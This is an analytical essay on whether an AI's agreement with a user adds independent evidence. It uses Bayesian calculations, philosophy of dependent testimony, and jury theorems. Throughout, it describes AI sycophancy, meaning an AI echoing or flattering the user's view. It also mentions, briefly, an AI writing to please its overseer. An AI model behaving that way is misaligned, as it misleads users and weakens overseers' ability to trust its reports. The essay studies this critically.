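# Measuring whether AI advice adds independent evidence or repeats the user's own view

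## When an AI's agreement counts as a second opinion

People often ask AI systems to check what they already believe. A doctor might describe a suspected diagnosis to a chatbot, or an analyst might paste in a conclusion and ask whether it holds. A reply that agrees can be evidence, much as a second doctor's agreement would be, or it can just restate the person's own belief. How strong the evidence is depends on how accurate the AI is and how independent its judgement is of the person's. Independence is much harder to judge from the reply than accuracy. Philosophers, statisticians and psychologists studied this problem in witnesses and jurors long before language models existed, and researchers on human–AI decisions have adopted many of their concepts.

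A reviewer checking a scientific manuscript is 70% sure that one of its claims is true. She tells an AI this, and it agrees with her. When the AI works on its own, it is right about claims of this kind 80% of the time. How sure should she now be?

### The update under independence

Her 70% is her prior, the probability she gives the claim before hearing the AI. The calculation is easiest in odds, the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so 70% becomes 7:3. The likelihood ratio of the AI's reply is how much more probable the reply is if the claim is true than if it is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) explains that for a diagnostic test this ratio is the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate, and that multiplying the old odds by it gives the new odds. If the AI is equally accurate on true and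 false claims, it endorses 80% of the true ones and 20% of the false ones, a ratio of 4. Her new odds are then 7:3 times 4, which is 28:3, or about 90%. If the AI had disagreed, she would have divided by 4 and ended at 7:12, or about 37%.

Counting gives the same answer. Of 100 claims she is this confident about, 70 are true if her confidence is well calibrated. The AI endorses 56 of those and 6 of the 30 false ones. So it agrees with her 62 times, and she is right in 56 of the 62.

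An accuracy of 80% does not guarantee a ratio of 4. An AI that endorses 95% of true claims and 35% of false ones is also right 80% of the time when half the claims are true, but its "yes" has a ratio of only 2.7, which would raise the reviewer's confidence to 86%. Agreement from a source that readily endorses claims is weaker evidence, even when neither the source nor the reviewer has influenced the other.

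The bigger assumption is conditional independence, which means that once the truth is fixed, knowing one party's judgement doesn't help predict the other's. *Independent Opinions?* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2013) uses jurors to explain why the truth has to be fixed first. Competent jurors' opinions correlate because each tracks the facts. If one competent juror thinks the defendant is guilty, guilt becomes more likely, and so does a guilty opinion from the next juror. Frequent agreement between the reviewer and the AI is therefore expected if both are competent. The assumption fails when their judgements remain correlated after the truth is fixed. In Dietrich and Spiekermann's example, if sunshine makes every juror more lenient, one juror's vote helps predict another's even among innocent defendants.

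Multiplying probabilities without checking for independence can give a badly wrong result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) recounts the trial of Sally Clark, whose two infant sons died within a few weeks of birth. A paediatrician put the chance of one sudden infant death in a family like hers at 1 in 8,543 and squared it to get 1 in 73 million for two. But genes or a shared home could well make a second death more likely after a first. The court convicted Clark of murder, and an appeal later overturned the conviction.

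The reviewer needs to know how often the AI agrees with her when she is wrong. The AI's accuracy is not enough to determine this. In both columns of the table below, which uses invented figures for illustration, the reviewer is right on 70 claims in 100 and the AI is right on 80.

| Of 100 claims | Independent given the truth | Dependent |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 56 | 64 |
| Reviewer right, AI wrong | 14 | 6 |
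| Reviewer wrong, AI right | 24 | 16 |
| Both wrong | 6 | 14 |

In the dependent column, the two agree on 78 claims and are right on 64 of them, so her chance of being right when they agree is 82%, compared with 90% under independence. The likelihood ratio of the AI's "yes" falls from 4 to about 2, although both are as accurate as before. Disagreement is now stronger evidence that she is wrong, since she is right in only 6 of the 22 disputes, or 27%, compared with 37% under independence. In the extreme case, the AI would be what the philosopher Alvin Goldman called a non-discriminating reflector, a source as likely to repeat a false belief as a true one, and its agreement would leave her chance of being right at 70%.

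### Influence, evidence and background

*The problem of dependency* (Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado, 2025) describes a hypothetical patient waiting for a diagnosis from two doctors. The doctors may have passed information to each other (direct influence), worked from the same test results (shared evidence), or had similar training (shared background). All three possibilities also apply when one of the doctors is an AI.

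Direct influence comes through the prompt. An AI's blind answer is the one it gives when the prompt leaves out the user's view, and its exposed answer is the one it gives when the prompt includes it. The 80% in the example is a rate for blind answers, but the reviewer heard an exposed answer, which may not follow the same pattern. For example, the dependent column could arise if the AI's blind answers matched the independent column but, after reading her opinion, it switched from eight right answers to her wrong ones and from eight wrong answers to her right ones, leaving it still right 80% of the time.

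Sycophancy is an AI's tendency to move towards the user's stated view further than the evidence warrants. Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, similarly define its epistemic form as expressed support for a factual claim that follows the user's apparent stance more than any new evidence from the user justifies. Warmth and genuine agreement are not sycophancy.

A sycophantic answer can also be true. According to *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), a popular definition of sycophancy is giving responses that match the user's beliefs over truthful ones. Read strictly, that definition would exclude the eight claims on which the AI switched from a wrong answer to the reviewer's right one. The definition in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) does not require a factual error. It seems better for weighing agreement, because repeating a user's belief does not provide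 a second opinion, even when the belief is true.

An AI can be right to shift towards the user's view. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) point out in *BASIL* that a rational agent should treat a user's opinion as evidence, and a competent reviewer's 70% confidence in a claim is worth something. But a user can overcount the answer of an AI that has seen her opinion, even if the AI is entirely free of sycophancy. Suppose the AI has its own evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4, takes her 70% at face value, combines the two and replies that the claim is about 90% likely. That is the correct final answer. If she treats it as a fresh report and multiplies it into her own 7:3 odds, she gets 196:9, or 96%, and has counted her own opinion twice. This error is called correlation neglect, which means treating dependent sources as independent. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026)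 describes it as mistaking agreement between sources for independent corroboration.

The reviewer and the AI share evidence when she has pasted the manuscript into the conversation, because both then judge the claim from the same pages. An example from Pilditch and colleagues illustrates how much less a second opinion adds when evidence is shared. Two friends, Alex and Jessie, each say that a storm is coming. Weather forecasts are right 80% of the time, and the published figures can be reproduced by assuming that each friend also relays a forecast correctly 80% of the time. Starting from 50%, Alex's word raises the probability of a storm to 68%. Jessie's word then raises it to 82% if she heard a separate forecast, but only to 76% if she heard the same one as Alex.

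Jessie's agreement makes it less likely that Alex misheard the forecast, but it doesn't make the forecast more reliable. Similarly, if an AI has read the same manuscript as the reviewer and agrees with her, she has some assurance that she read it correctly, but hardly any that its data are sound.

Shared background is harder to notice, because nothing in the conversation reveals it. Developers train language models on text that includes the kinds of textbooks, reference works and articles that taught the reviewer her subject. If a standard textbook in her field gives a rule of thumb that fails for small samples, she and the AI may both apply it, even if neither has heard the other's view and they are reading different documents. In Pilditch and colleagues' diagrams, a shared background connects to each source's reliability, whereas shared evidence connects directly to the reports. Finding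 one party wrong on a certain kind of question is therefore a reason to trust the other less on that kind of question too.

The boundary between evidence and background is not always sharp. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) combines both into one quantity, the overlap λ, which is the share of the AI's evidence that the human already has. This evidence consists of "cues", which include physical principles and patterns from earlier problems as well as features of the current question. A person and an AI overlap much more when both rely on the standard textbook derivation than when they reach the answer by different reasoning. Two AIs with different training texts can overlap to different degrees with the same person.

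The discount for shared background probably can't be calculated exactly. Pilditch and colleagues add a third friend, Danny, who has talked to Alex and Jessie and is the only one the listener hears from. Whether Alex and Jessie had separate forecasts matters as much as before. Yet the standard Bayesian network (a diagram of which variables depend on which, with a table of probabilities for each) can't be used to calculate how much weight Danny's report deserves. Someone must first enter the probabilities of Danny's reports given what he heard, and those numbers would already have to include the right discount for dependence. A language model looks like an extreme case of the same problem, because it draws on a vast number of sources, many of whom had read one another.

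Conditional independence therefore requires more than keeping the parties apart. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, link it to an idealised arrangement in which the person and the AI each reach a judgement without seeing the other's, and they call this a tractable and realistic baseline. This arrangement rules out direct influence, but the common manuscript and the common textbook remain. By Dietrich and Spiekermann's reasoning, any common cause besides the truth can be enough to violate conditional independence.

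Suppose the reviewer keeps records for a year and they match the dependent column of the table. She now knows that agreement should bring her confidence to about 82%, which is all she needs to weigh the next reply as long as nothing changes. But she doesn't know whether the AI is following her, both are relying on the same flawed data, or both have learned the same bad rule. Any mixture of these could produce the same four numbers, so she has to change something to tell them apart. If the AI is following her, leaving her opinion out of the prompt moves the figures back towards the independent column. If the data are at fault, leaving out her opinion makes no difference, but a separate dataset would help. If they share a bad rule, neither change would help, and she would need a person or a model that had learned the subject differently.

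### Advice and oversight

A human–AI pair can serve two purposes, advice and oversight. In advice, the user has a question, hears the AI's view and then makes the final decision. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) describes this as the dominant arrangement for predictive AI alongside human experts. In oversight, the AI has produced something, such as an answer, code or a plan, and a person, the overseer, decides whether to accept it.

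Direct influence tends to run in opposite directions in advice and oversight. A user seeking advice often speaks first, so the danger is that the AI adopts the user's view. An overseer usually reads the AI's output before forming a view and may adopt the AI's, though an AI that can tell what the overseer hopes to find may still write to please. Shared evidence and shared background affect both uses alike.

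In either role, the second judgement is valuable where it is right and the first is wrong. For the reviewer seeking advice, this happens in 24 of 100 claims under independence and 16 of 100 in the dependent column, but she still has to recognise those claims. Campagner and colleagues prove that, if the final decision always follows the two parties when they agree, the pair is more accurate than either alone only if each party is right in more than half of the disputes decided in its favour. Under independence, the reviewer is right in 14 of her 38 disputes with the AI. She would be 70% accurate if she always kept her own answer and 80% accurate if she always deferred. To do better than the AI, she has to identify disputes in which she has a particular reason to think it is wrong. Settling every dispute correctly would make her 94% accurate under independence and 86% accurate in the dependent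 column.

In oversight the roles are reversed, with the AI answering first and the human checking its answer. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) uses "opportunity" for the share of items on which the human is right and the AI wrong, and "risk" for the share on which the human would replace a right answer with a wrong one. If the reviewer acts as overseer, the opportunity is 14% under independence and 6% in the dependent column. The correction rate, meaning the share of the AI's errors on which the human is right, drops from 14 in 20 to 6 in 20. The same dependence removed a third of the useful cases for the user seeking advice, and it removes more than half for the overseer. The proportion is larger because the AI makes fewer errors than she does, so the eight extra shared errors come out of a smaller number she could have caught.

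## The theory of dependent testimony

*Experts* (Goldman 2001) describes a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Each follower is as reliable as the guru, because they hold the same opinions. If a novice gave weight to every reliable person, the guru's view would gain support with each convert. Goldman argues that a novice who knows how the followers form their beliefs should count the guru once and ignore the rest. His proof applies to a user and an AI with little change.

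### What a second believer adds

Call the first believer X, the second Y and the claim H. A novice who learns that X believes H multiplies her odds by X's likelihood ratio:

P(X believes H | H is true) ÷ P(X believes H | H is false)

If she learns that both believe it, she needs the ratio for the two beliefs together. The probability that two things both happen is the probability of one times the probability of the other given the first. Applying this rule above and below the line splits the ratio for the pair into two factors. One is X's ratio, unchanged. The other is the ratio of Y's agreement:

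P(Y believes H | X believes H, H is true) ÷ P(Y believes H | X believes H, H is false)

This ratio captures all the evidence Y adds. It measures how much more likely Y is to share X's belief when the belief is true than when it is false. If Y follows X blindly, Y is certain to share the belief in both cases, so the ratio is 1 and their agreement is no stronger evidence than X's belief alone.

The ratio is still 1 if Y follows X only 80% of the time, or 40%, as long as Y follows X's false beliefs as often as the true ones. Goldman calls such a Y a non-discriminating reflector. An AI would be one if it endorsed 80% of the reviewer's true claims and 80% of her false ones. She might take its disagreement with a fifth of her claims as a sign of independence, but neither its agreement nor its disagreement would be evidence of whether she was right.

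Y's agreement counts only if the novice has a reason to think the ratio is above 1, and Goldman gives two. Y may have reached H without relying on X, as when two scientists run separate experiments. Or Y may have listened to X's reasons, looked for objections that X never considered, and agreed only after answering them. Either way, Y could have rejected H if X had wrongly accepted it.

The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a novice may presume that experts are independent until she has reason to doubt it. Goldman disagreed, because two people in the same field have very often learned from the same third expert, even if neither has influenced the other. Pollock's presumption seems even less justified for a language model trained on the field's literature.

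A user who asks an AI about her own belief is both X and the listener, so her prior already includes X's likelihood ratio. If the reviewer started at even odds and her judgement is right 70% of the time, whether a claim is true or false, her own reading has a likelihood ratio of 7:3. This gives the 70% confidence she brings to the conversation. She should multiply those 7:3 odds only by the likelihood ratio of the AI's agreement.

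### An AI that sometimes repeats the user

In this example, whose figures are invented, the AI repeats the reviewer's view with probability *s* and otherwise gives its blind answer, which is right 80% of the time. If she believes a true claim, the AI agrees with probability *s* + 0.8(1 − *s*). If she believes a false one, it agrees with probability *s* + 0.2(1 − *s*). The first probability divided by the second is the likelihood ratio of the AI's agreement.

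| Probability of repeating her (*s*) | Claims in 100 on which it agrees | Ratio of its agreement | Her confidence if it agrees | Her confidence if it disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62 | 4 | 90% | 37% |
| 0.5 | 81 | 1.5 | 78% | 37% |
| 0.8 | 92 | 1.14 | 73% | 37% |
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 70% | never happens |

Agreement quickly loses value as evidence when the AI repeats the user more often. At *s* = 0.5, the AI still judges independently half the time, but its agreement has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5. It endorses 60% of her mistakes, up from 20% without repetition, and 90% of her correct beliefs, up from 80%. The increase is smaller for correct beliefs because the AI would have endorsed most of them anyway.

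Disagreement keeps its full evidential value at every *s* below 1. An AI that is repeating the reviewer's view never contradicts her, so a contradiction must come from its own answer. It contradicts a true belief with probability 0.2(1 − *s*) and a false one with probability 0.8(1 − *s*), so the ratio is 1/4 whatever the value of *s*. Repetition only makes disagreement rarer, reducing it from 38 claims in 100 at *s* = 0 to about 8 at *s* = 0.8. If the reviewer suspects that an AI tends to flatter her, she should therefore discount its praise heavily but still give its objections full weight.

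This asymmetry depends on three assumptions. The AI's blind answers must be conditionally independent of the reviewer's judgement. Whether the AI repeats her view must not depend on whether the claim is true or on what its own answer would have been. When it isn't giving its own answer, it must always agree with her. Barnett, in *Belief Dependence*, describes a student who violates the last condition. He rolls a die and copies his neighbour's answer unless he gets a six, in which case he writes the opposite. Suppose the AI behaves like this student on half the claims and gives its own answer on the other half. Some of its objections are then random, so an objection lowers the reviewer's confidence only to 47%.

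An AI's disagreement can also be stronger evidence if the AI sometimes repeats the reviewer. Suppose its own evidence would make it right 95% of the time on half of the claims and 65% of the time on the other half, still averaging 80%. If it repeats the reviewer whenever its evidence is weak, it contradicts her only when its evidence is strong, and an objection lowers her confidence from 70% to 11%. An objection from an AI that never repeated her would lower it to 37%. Pilditch, Hahn and colleagues (2020), in *Dependencies in evidential reports*, prove more generally that when reports contradict one another, or only some of them are available, they can support a hypothesis more if one source depends on another than if the sources are independent.

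The dependent column of the reviewer's earlier table, where she was right in 27% of disputes, falls between these cases. Where she was right, the AI would have given 14 wrong answers on its own, and it gave up 8 of them. Where she was wrong, it would have given 24 right answers, and it also gave up 8. It followed her more readily when she was right, so its remaining objections were more often correct.

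The value of *s* may also differ from one opinion to the next. In another of Barnett's examples, a student copies his neighbour's answer when she has noted that she is 90% sure, the most confident she ever gets. When she is less sure, he works the problem out himself, and only in those cases does his agreement add evidence. Barnett concludes that dependence belongs to particular opinions rather than to sources. If an AI yields mainly to users who sound certain, its agreement gives those users the least evidence.

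### Followers who check before agreeing

Many people who follow an expert are less passive than the guru's followers. Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, rejects the general principle that wholly dependent opinions add nothing, and argues that Goldman's proof of it relies on an illegitimate assumption. Alves and Posselt explain the objection in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, a Portuguese-language survey of the dispute. The probabilities in the proof measure how confident the novice should rationally be, given her evidence, so they can change when she learns that Y follows X. For example, people who repeat a meteorologist's forecasts may be poor forecasters themselves but still be good at judging meteorologists. If sensible people who know a forecaster's record rely on her, that is a reason to trust her forecast.

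An invented case shows how this can work. A novice thinks a forecaster is equally likely to be good (right 90% of the time) or useless (right half the time). She starts with even odds of rain, and a forecast of rain raises her confidence to 70%. Her neighbour never looks at the sky, but he always repeats what good forecasters say and repeats what useless ones say half the time. When the novice hears him repeat this forecast, her confidence in rain should rise to 77%.

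On Alves and Posselt's account, Coady would count the neighbour as a non-discriminating reflector, since he believes whatever the forecaster believes, whether it is true or false. But true forecasts come disproportionately from good forecasters, so from the novice's perspective the neighbour repeats 82% of true forecasts and 58% of false ones. His agreement therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1.4, and Goldman's formula yields the 77% without amendment. The case does refute a looser principle in Goldman's paper, that a listener who knows two people are totally non-independent should not update at all on the second person's agreement, if "non-independent" only means that one person got the belief from the other. The principle holds if the word describes the novice's probabilities.

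An AI could do what the neighbour does if it deferred only to users who seemed to know their subject. Its agreement would then imply that it judged the user competent. The reviewer probably wouldn't learn much from that, because she knows her own training and the AI can judge her by little more than how expert she sounds. An editor who had never met her might learn more. If the AI defers to everybody, its deference is not evidence of anyone's competence.

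The philosopher Jennifer Lackey made a broader case in 2013. She distinguishes two kinds of dependence. In autonomous dependence, a person assesses a source's reliability, watches for contrary evidence and compares the claim with what they already believe. In non-autonomous dependence, the person accepts whatever the source says. Barnett explains the argument with a logic exam in which Anna gives one answer and Beth gives the opposite one, which Chad copies. Lackey thinks Chad's answer adds support if he double-checked Beth's, or at least considered whether she was good at logic, but adds none if he simply repeated it. Her reason is that someone who simply repeats an answer isn't thinking rationally and so isn't Beth's equal as a judge. In her view, this makes a special principle about dependence unnecessary.

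Barnett replies with a case in which everyone thinks rationally and nobody copies, but extra opinions still add no evidence. Millions of people judge a chicken's sex from the way it struts, using a method that is 90% reliable and that nobody ever misapplies. They all say that the bird is male. An onlooker should be 90% confident, just as if she had heard only one of them. Some may have discovered the method for themselves, so causal influence can't explain why the extra verdicts are redundant. Barnett's explanation is that the onlooker could tell in advance that they would all agree. On this account, an opinion adds no evidence if someone who knew how the parties form their beliefs could have predicted it with certainty from another opinion already counted.

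This also explains most of Lackey's examples. If an onlooker doesn't know what Chad thinks of Beth's ability, she learns from his copying that he thinks well of it. If she already knows that he trusts Beth, the copying adds nothing, and his good opinion of Beth would be worth just as much if he had missed the exam. Double-checking counts only if it sometimes changes the answer. Barnett supposes that Chad catches half of Beth's mistakes, in which case Chad's agreement has some value of its own. It would have none if he never changed an answer he had copied, however long he spent checking.

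Suppose the reviewer now gives the AI her full reasoning, and the AI checks it before replying. The table compares several invented cases. The last row is for an AI that answers blind, without seeing her reasoning.

| What the AI does | Objects when she is right | Objects when she is wrong | Ratio of its agreement | Her confidence if it agrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks but never objects | 0% | 0% | 1 | 70% |
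| Objects at random | 30% | 30% | 1 | 70% |
| Catches half her errors, with no false alarms | 0% | 50% | 2 | 82% |
| Catches half her errors, with some false alarms | 20% | 50% | 1.6 | 79% |
| Gives its blind answer | 20% | 80% | 4 | 90% |

The top row is a problem for Lackey's criterion. An AI could write several paragraphs assessing each step, as an autonomous thinker would, and still be certain to approve. The paragraphs might contain an argument the reviewer hadn't thought of, which she could weigh on its merits, but the approval itself would add no evidence. The second row shows that unpredictability isn't sufficient either. If an AI objects at random, no one can foresee its objections, but its agreement still adds no evidence. Barnett accepts this about the student with the die, whose answer combines his neighbour's opinion with irrelevant noise. Agreement adds evidence only if errors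 make it less likely, which they can't do when the agreement is certain in advance.

When one person has persuaded another with an argument, Barnett recommends asking how likely the listener was to accept a good argument and how likely to accept a bad one. Goldman's ratio divides the first probability by the second. Both probabilities also depend on the speaker, since a charismatic one may persuade the listener with either kind of argument. A user who writes persuasively poses the equivalent danger for an AI. The more a fluent case for a false claim sways the AI, the closer the ratio gets to 1, even if the AI responds only to the user's arguments and never to her opinion as such.

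Goldman had already allowed for followers who test the reasons they hear, and his formula still holds after the dispute. The dispute changes the evidence a user should look for. She needs to know how often the AI would have objected if she had been wrong, and how often it objects when she is right. She can conclude very little from the fact that it saw her view first or went through the steps of checking it.

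### Why more independence is not always better

It might still seem that, other things being equal, we should prefer the more independent of two advisers. In *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy*, Dellsén tries to prove a similar claim about groups of experts, that their agreement is a better guide to the truth when they are more autonomous. Dellsén calls an expert autonomous to the extent that other experts' verdicts don't directly influence hers, though their arguments may. For example, a doctor giving a second opinion may set aside the first doctor's diagnosis and report only what the symptoms and test results suggest to her, even if her considered belief also takes that diagnosis into account. A user who asks an AI for a blind answer is asking it to do the same.

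Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, shows that Dellsén's proof depends on the assumption that more and less autonomous groups are equally likely to agree on a hypothesis when it is true. Since less autonomous groups agree more often overall, all of their extra agreement must then be on false hypotheses. If one instead assumes that the groups are equally likely to agree on false hypotheses, the same algebra favours the less autonomous group. Probabilistic independence alone can't settle which assumption is right, so the argument also needs a claim about how people or groups actually reason. Wright proposes that experts who bring more varied criticism to a hypothesis are less likely to accept it in error.

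If the AI is swayed by the reviewer's view, their agreement can become stronger or weaker evidence that they are right. When they judge independently, they agree on 62 claims in 100 and are right on 56 of those, so she can be 90% sure of a claim they agree on. Suppose only her good arguments persuade the AI, and it corrects the 14 wrong answers it would have given where she was right. They then agree on 76 claims and are right on 70, which raises the figure to 92%. If the AI instead yields only to her mistakes, and gives up 12 right answers, they agree on 74 claims and are right on 56, which lowers it to 76%.

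In these two cases the AI's accuracy changes along with its dependence, to 94% and 68%. If the two accuracies stay at 70% and 80%, every extra claim that both get right comes with another that both get wrong, so more dependence lowers the value of agreement. The intuition in favour of independence is therefore correct when individual accuracies are fixed.

An AI whose errors fall on different claims from the reviewer's is a better check on her beliefs than one whose errors are merely unrelated to hers. Barnett points out that two reliable people with complementary skills may agree less often than independent judges would, because each is strong where the other is weak. At the extreme, the reviewer and the AI would never make the same mistake, so they would agree on only 50 claims, all of them true.

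A further exception concerns sources of unknown quality. The variety-of-evidence thesis, a long-standing view in the philosophy of science, holds that varied evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly than repeated evidence of one kind, other things being equal. Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, test this thesis with a model in which a scientist doesn't know whether an instrument is perfectly reliable or a randomiser that gives a positive report with a fixed probability whatever the truth. They prove that a second positive report from the same instrument always adds support. Whether one from a new instrument would have added more depends on how reliable the instruments are likely to be.

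Pilditch and colleagues describe two opposing effects behind this result. Other things being equal, positive reports from two instruments confirm the hypothesis more than repeated reports from one. But repeated positive reports from one instrument also make it more likely that the instrument works. Suppose an instrument has only a 10% chance of being reliable, and an unreliable one gives positive reports at random 20% of the time. In the simplest version of the model, where the instrument tests the hypothesis directly, one positive report raises the scientist's confidence in the hypothesis from 50% to 61%. A second positive report raises it to 71% if it comes from a new instrument, but to 79% if it comes from the same one. An unreliable instrument would give two positive reports in a row only 4% of the time, so getting two is good evidence that the instrument is reliable.

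This exception is little help to someone who puts the same question to a sycophantic AI twice. Let *r* be the probability that the source is reliable and *a* the probability that an unreliable source says "yes". In the simple version, a second "yes" from the same source is stronger evidence than a "yes" from a new one only if 2*a* + *r*/(1 − *r*) is less than 1, so *a* must be below a half. An unreliable AI that always agrees with the user has an *a* of 1. Suppose a user is 50% confident in her view, and the AI is equally likely to be perfectly reliable or to always agree with her. Its first "yes" raises her confidence to 67%, and its second adds nothing. A "yes" from another AI, with its own separate even chance of being reliable, would raise it to 80%.

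Treating unreliable sources as randomisers is questionable for many other sources too. *The independence condition in the variety-of-evidence thesis (2013)* models them as systematically biased instead, and the thesis then holds when fully independent sources are compared with fully dependent ones. But when independence varies by degree, more independence still doesn't always mean stronger confirmation. *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* assumes that reliable instruments make random errors and that biased ones are not completely predictable. The thesis then fails in a considerably smaller range of cases than in Bovens and Hartmann's model. The paper also objects that in their model a long run of consistent reports from one instrument never begins to look too good to be true.

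With an AI, the reviewer can calculate how strong that suspicion should be. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that her AI always gives its blind answer and that it always repeats her. She tries it on ten claims, each of which she is 70% sure of, and it agrees every time. An AI giving blind answers would do that less than 1% of the time, so she should now be about 99% sure that it is repeating her, and an eleventh agreement would add almost no evidence for the claim. If it had disagreed even once, she could have ruled out that it always repeats her, and each later agreement would have had the full ratio of 4.

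People appear to grasp some of this theory without applying it when they revise their beliefs. *Impact of sequential reports with different source dependencies*, by Madsen, Connor Desai and Pilditch, asked 465 people to judge whether a warehouse fire was arson. After one investigator reported that it was, participants could choose to hear from a second investigator who had read that report or from another who had not. They strongly preferred the one who had not. This preference was weaker when both came from different companies than the first investigator and examined different evidence, because more participants then thought the two reports would be equally useful. But after reading the reports, participants revised their belief in arson no differently for the independent investigator than for the other. The design may be partly responsible, because everyone read both second reports and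 had to imagine, when judging the independent one, that they hadn't seen the other. Still, a user could know that an AI's answer is better evidence when the AI hasn't seen the user's view, yet give the answer the same weight when it has.

### Sources that talk to one another

All of these calculations involve one or two sources whose connections are known. Pilditch and colleagues argue that Bayesian networks fail when sources share information with each other, as when Danny reports on the storm after talking to Alex and Jessie. They suppose that Danny says "storm" 70% of the time when both friends predicted one, 30% of the time when neither did, and 50% of the time when they disagreed. With these figures, his report of a storm raises its probability from 50% to 57%, whether the two friends heard the same forecast or separate ones. The result doesn't reflect the dependence between the friends,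 and Pilditch and colleagues conclude that someone would have to account for it manually in Danny's table of probabilities.

This conclusion goes too far. Suppose Danny says "storm" only when both friends predicted one. His word then carries the same weight as their two predictions together, which is 82% if they heard separate forecasts and 76% if they heard the same one. The network still gives the lower figure for a shared forecast, even though Danny's table is the same in both cases. The answers matched before because 70, 50 and 30 are evenly spaced. With even spacing, the chance that Danny says "storm" depends on how often each friend predicts one, not on how often both do at once.

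A network can calculate how much evidence Danny's report provides if someone supplies his actual reasoning habits, but it can't supply those habits or determine what they should be. Danny may have realised that his friends heard the same forecast and allowed for the overlap, or he may have counted the forecast twice. Replacing him with an ideal reasoner doesn't help, since the listener heard from the real Danny. The network also can't easily derive his reasoning from his own point of view, because Danny would have to be both an observer with his own beliefs and an item in someone else's picture of the evidence.

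Pilditch and colleagues also list more familiar obstacles. People rarely know who has talked to whom. Exact calculation becomes impractical as the number of sources grows. Standard Bayesian networks do not allow loops, which appear as soon as two people talk to each other. Researchers who simulate opinion in social networks therefore often have each simulated person treat all sources as independent. The simulated people then count shared evidence more than once and form more extreme beliefs than the data justify.

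All of these obstacles apply when a user consults a language model. Nobody can state the rule by which the model turns its training text into an answer, and the conversation adds a loop when the user takes a point from one reply and repeats it in her next message. She therefore can't derive the likelihood ratio of the model's agreement from a diagram of its sources, but she can treat the model as a single source and estimate the ratio from a record of how often it agreed with her when she was right and when she was wrong.

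## The theory of correlated jurors

A record of which claims the reviewer and her AI each got wrong can be summarized by three numbers: her error rate, the AI's error rate, and the correlation between their errors. Most of the theory about that correlation comes from research on how much each extra juror improves a jury's verdict.

The French mathematician Condorcet proved the basic theorem in 1785. He assumed that every juror in a guilty-or-innocent case is right with the same probability, above one half, and that the jurors' errors are independent. The majority's chance of being right then rises with the size of the jury (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty. If each juror is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time in a jury of three, 92% in a jury of 11, and more than 99% in a jury of 51.

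The majority is more accurate than a single juror because the jurors err independently. Their votes behave like tosses of a coin that lands on the right answer 70% of the time, so over many tosses the right answer almost always gets the majority. If the jurors always erred together, a majority vote of 51 would be right 70% of the time, the same as one juror.

Jurors who are kept apart can still be dependent because of what they share. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) lists shared concepts, methods, evidence such as witness reports, and conditions such as heat or noise. Dietrich and List argue in *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence* that in courtrooms and many expert panels, votes depend on a shared body of evidence rather than directly on the truth.

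We could restore independence by comparing only cases with all the same common causes. But in some of those cases the evidence is misleading, and each juror is more likely to be wrong than right. Extra jurors then make a wrong verdict more likely. Dietrich and Spiekermann work this out for a mixture of easy problems, on which each juror is right with probability *p*, and hard ones, on which each is right with probability 1 − *p*. As the jury grows, its accuracy approaches the share of problems that are easy. Suppose *p* is 80% and nine problems in ten are easy. One juror is right on 74% of problems, and no jury, however large, has an expected accuracy above 90%. The jurors' errors are independent on each problem, but across all problems they have a correlation of 0.17, because the jurors tend to fail on the same ones.

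Ladha showed in 1992 that jurors need not be strictly independent if the average correlation between pairs of them is low. Arrhenius and Markström (2024) state the result in *More, better or different?* as a lower bound. The majority is right with probability at least *d*²/(σ² + *d*²), where *d* is the expected number of correct votes beyond half the jury and σ² is the variance of the number of correct votes. Positive correlation increases the variance and so reduces the lower bound. For a very large jury whose members are each right 80% of the time, the bound is 85% at a correlation of 0.1 and 58% at 0.4, though the jury may do much better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) credits Berg (1993) with theorems in which more independence makes majorities more reliable and larger juries remain better despite some dependence.

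Negative correlation between jurors' errors is even better than independence. If exactly two of three jurors are right on every question, the jurors are right only two-thirds of the time on average, but the majority is always right.

With three or more jurors, pairwise correlations don't determine how accurate the majority is. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, describe three advisers who are all right half the time, all wrong a fifth of the time, and otherwise split two to one in favour of the right answer. Each is right 70% of the time and their errors correlate at 0.52, but their majority is right 80% of the time, slightly more often than the majority of three independent advisers with the same individual accuracy. With two parties, by contrast, the error rates and the correlation determine how often both are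 right, both are wrong, or only one is right.

### Opinion leaders

Boland, Proschan and Tong proposed a simple model of influence in 1989. Each juror copies the view of a non-voting opinion leader with probability π and otherwise votes on their own judgement. Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, translates π into an ordinary correlation. If the leader is exactly as accurate as the jurors, two jurors' votes have a correlation of π², because copying links their votes only when both of them do it.

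If the leader's accuracy *p̂* differs from the jurors' own accuracy *p*, the correlation is

ρ = π²·*p̂*(1 − *p̂*) / [μ(1 − μ)], where μ = π*p̂* + (1 − π)*p*

is how often a juror's final vote is right.

A fairly small amount of copying can cancel the advantage of a large jury. Suppose each juror copies a leader with probability π and otherwise votes independently, with an 80% chance of being right. If the leader is wrong, each juror votes correctly with probability 0.8(1 − π), which exceeds one half only if π is below 0.375. At that threshold, the correlation between two jurors' votes is only 0.14. A large jury outvotes a mistaken leader when π is below the threshold, but when π is above it, the jury almost always sides with the leader and is no more accurate than the leader alone.

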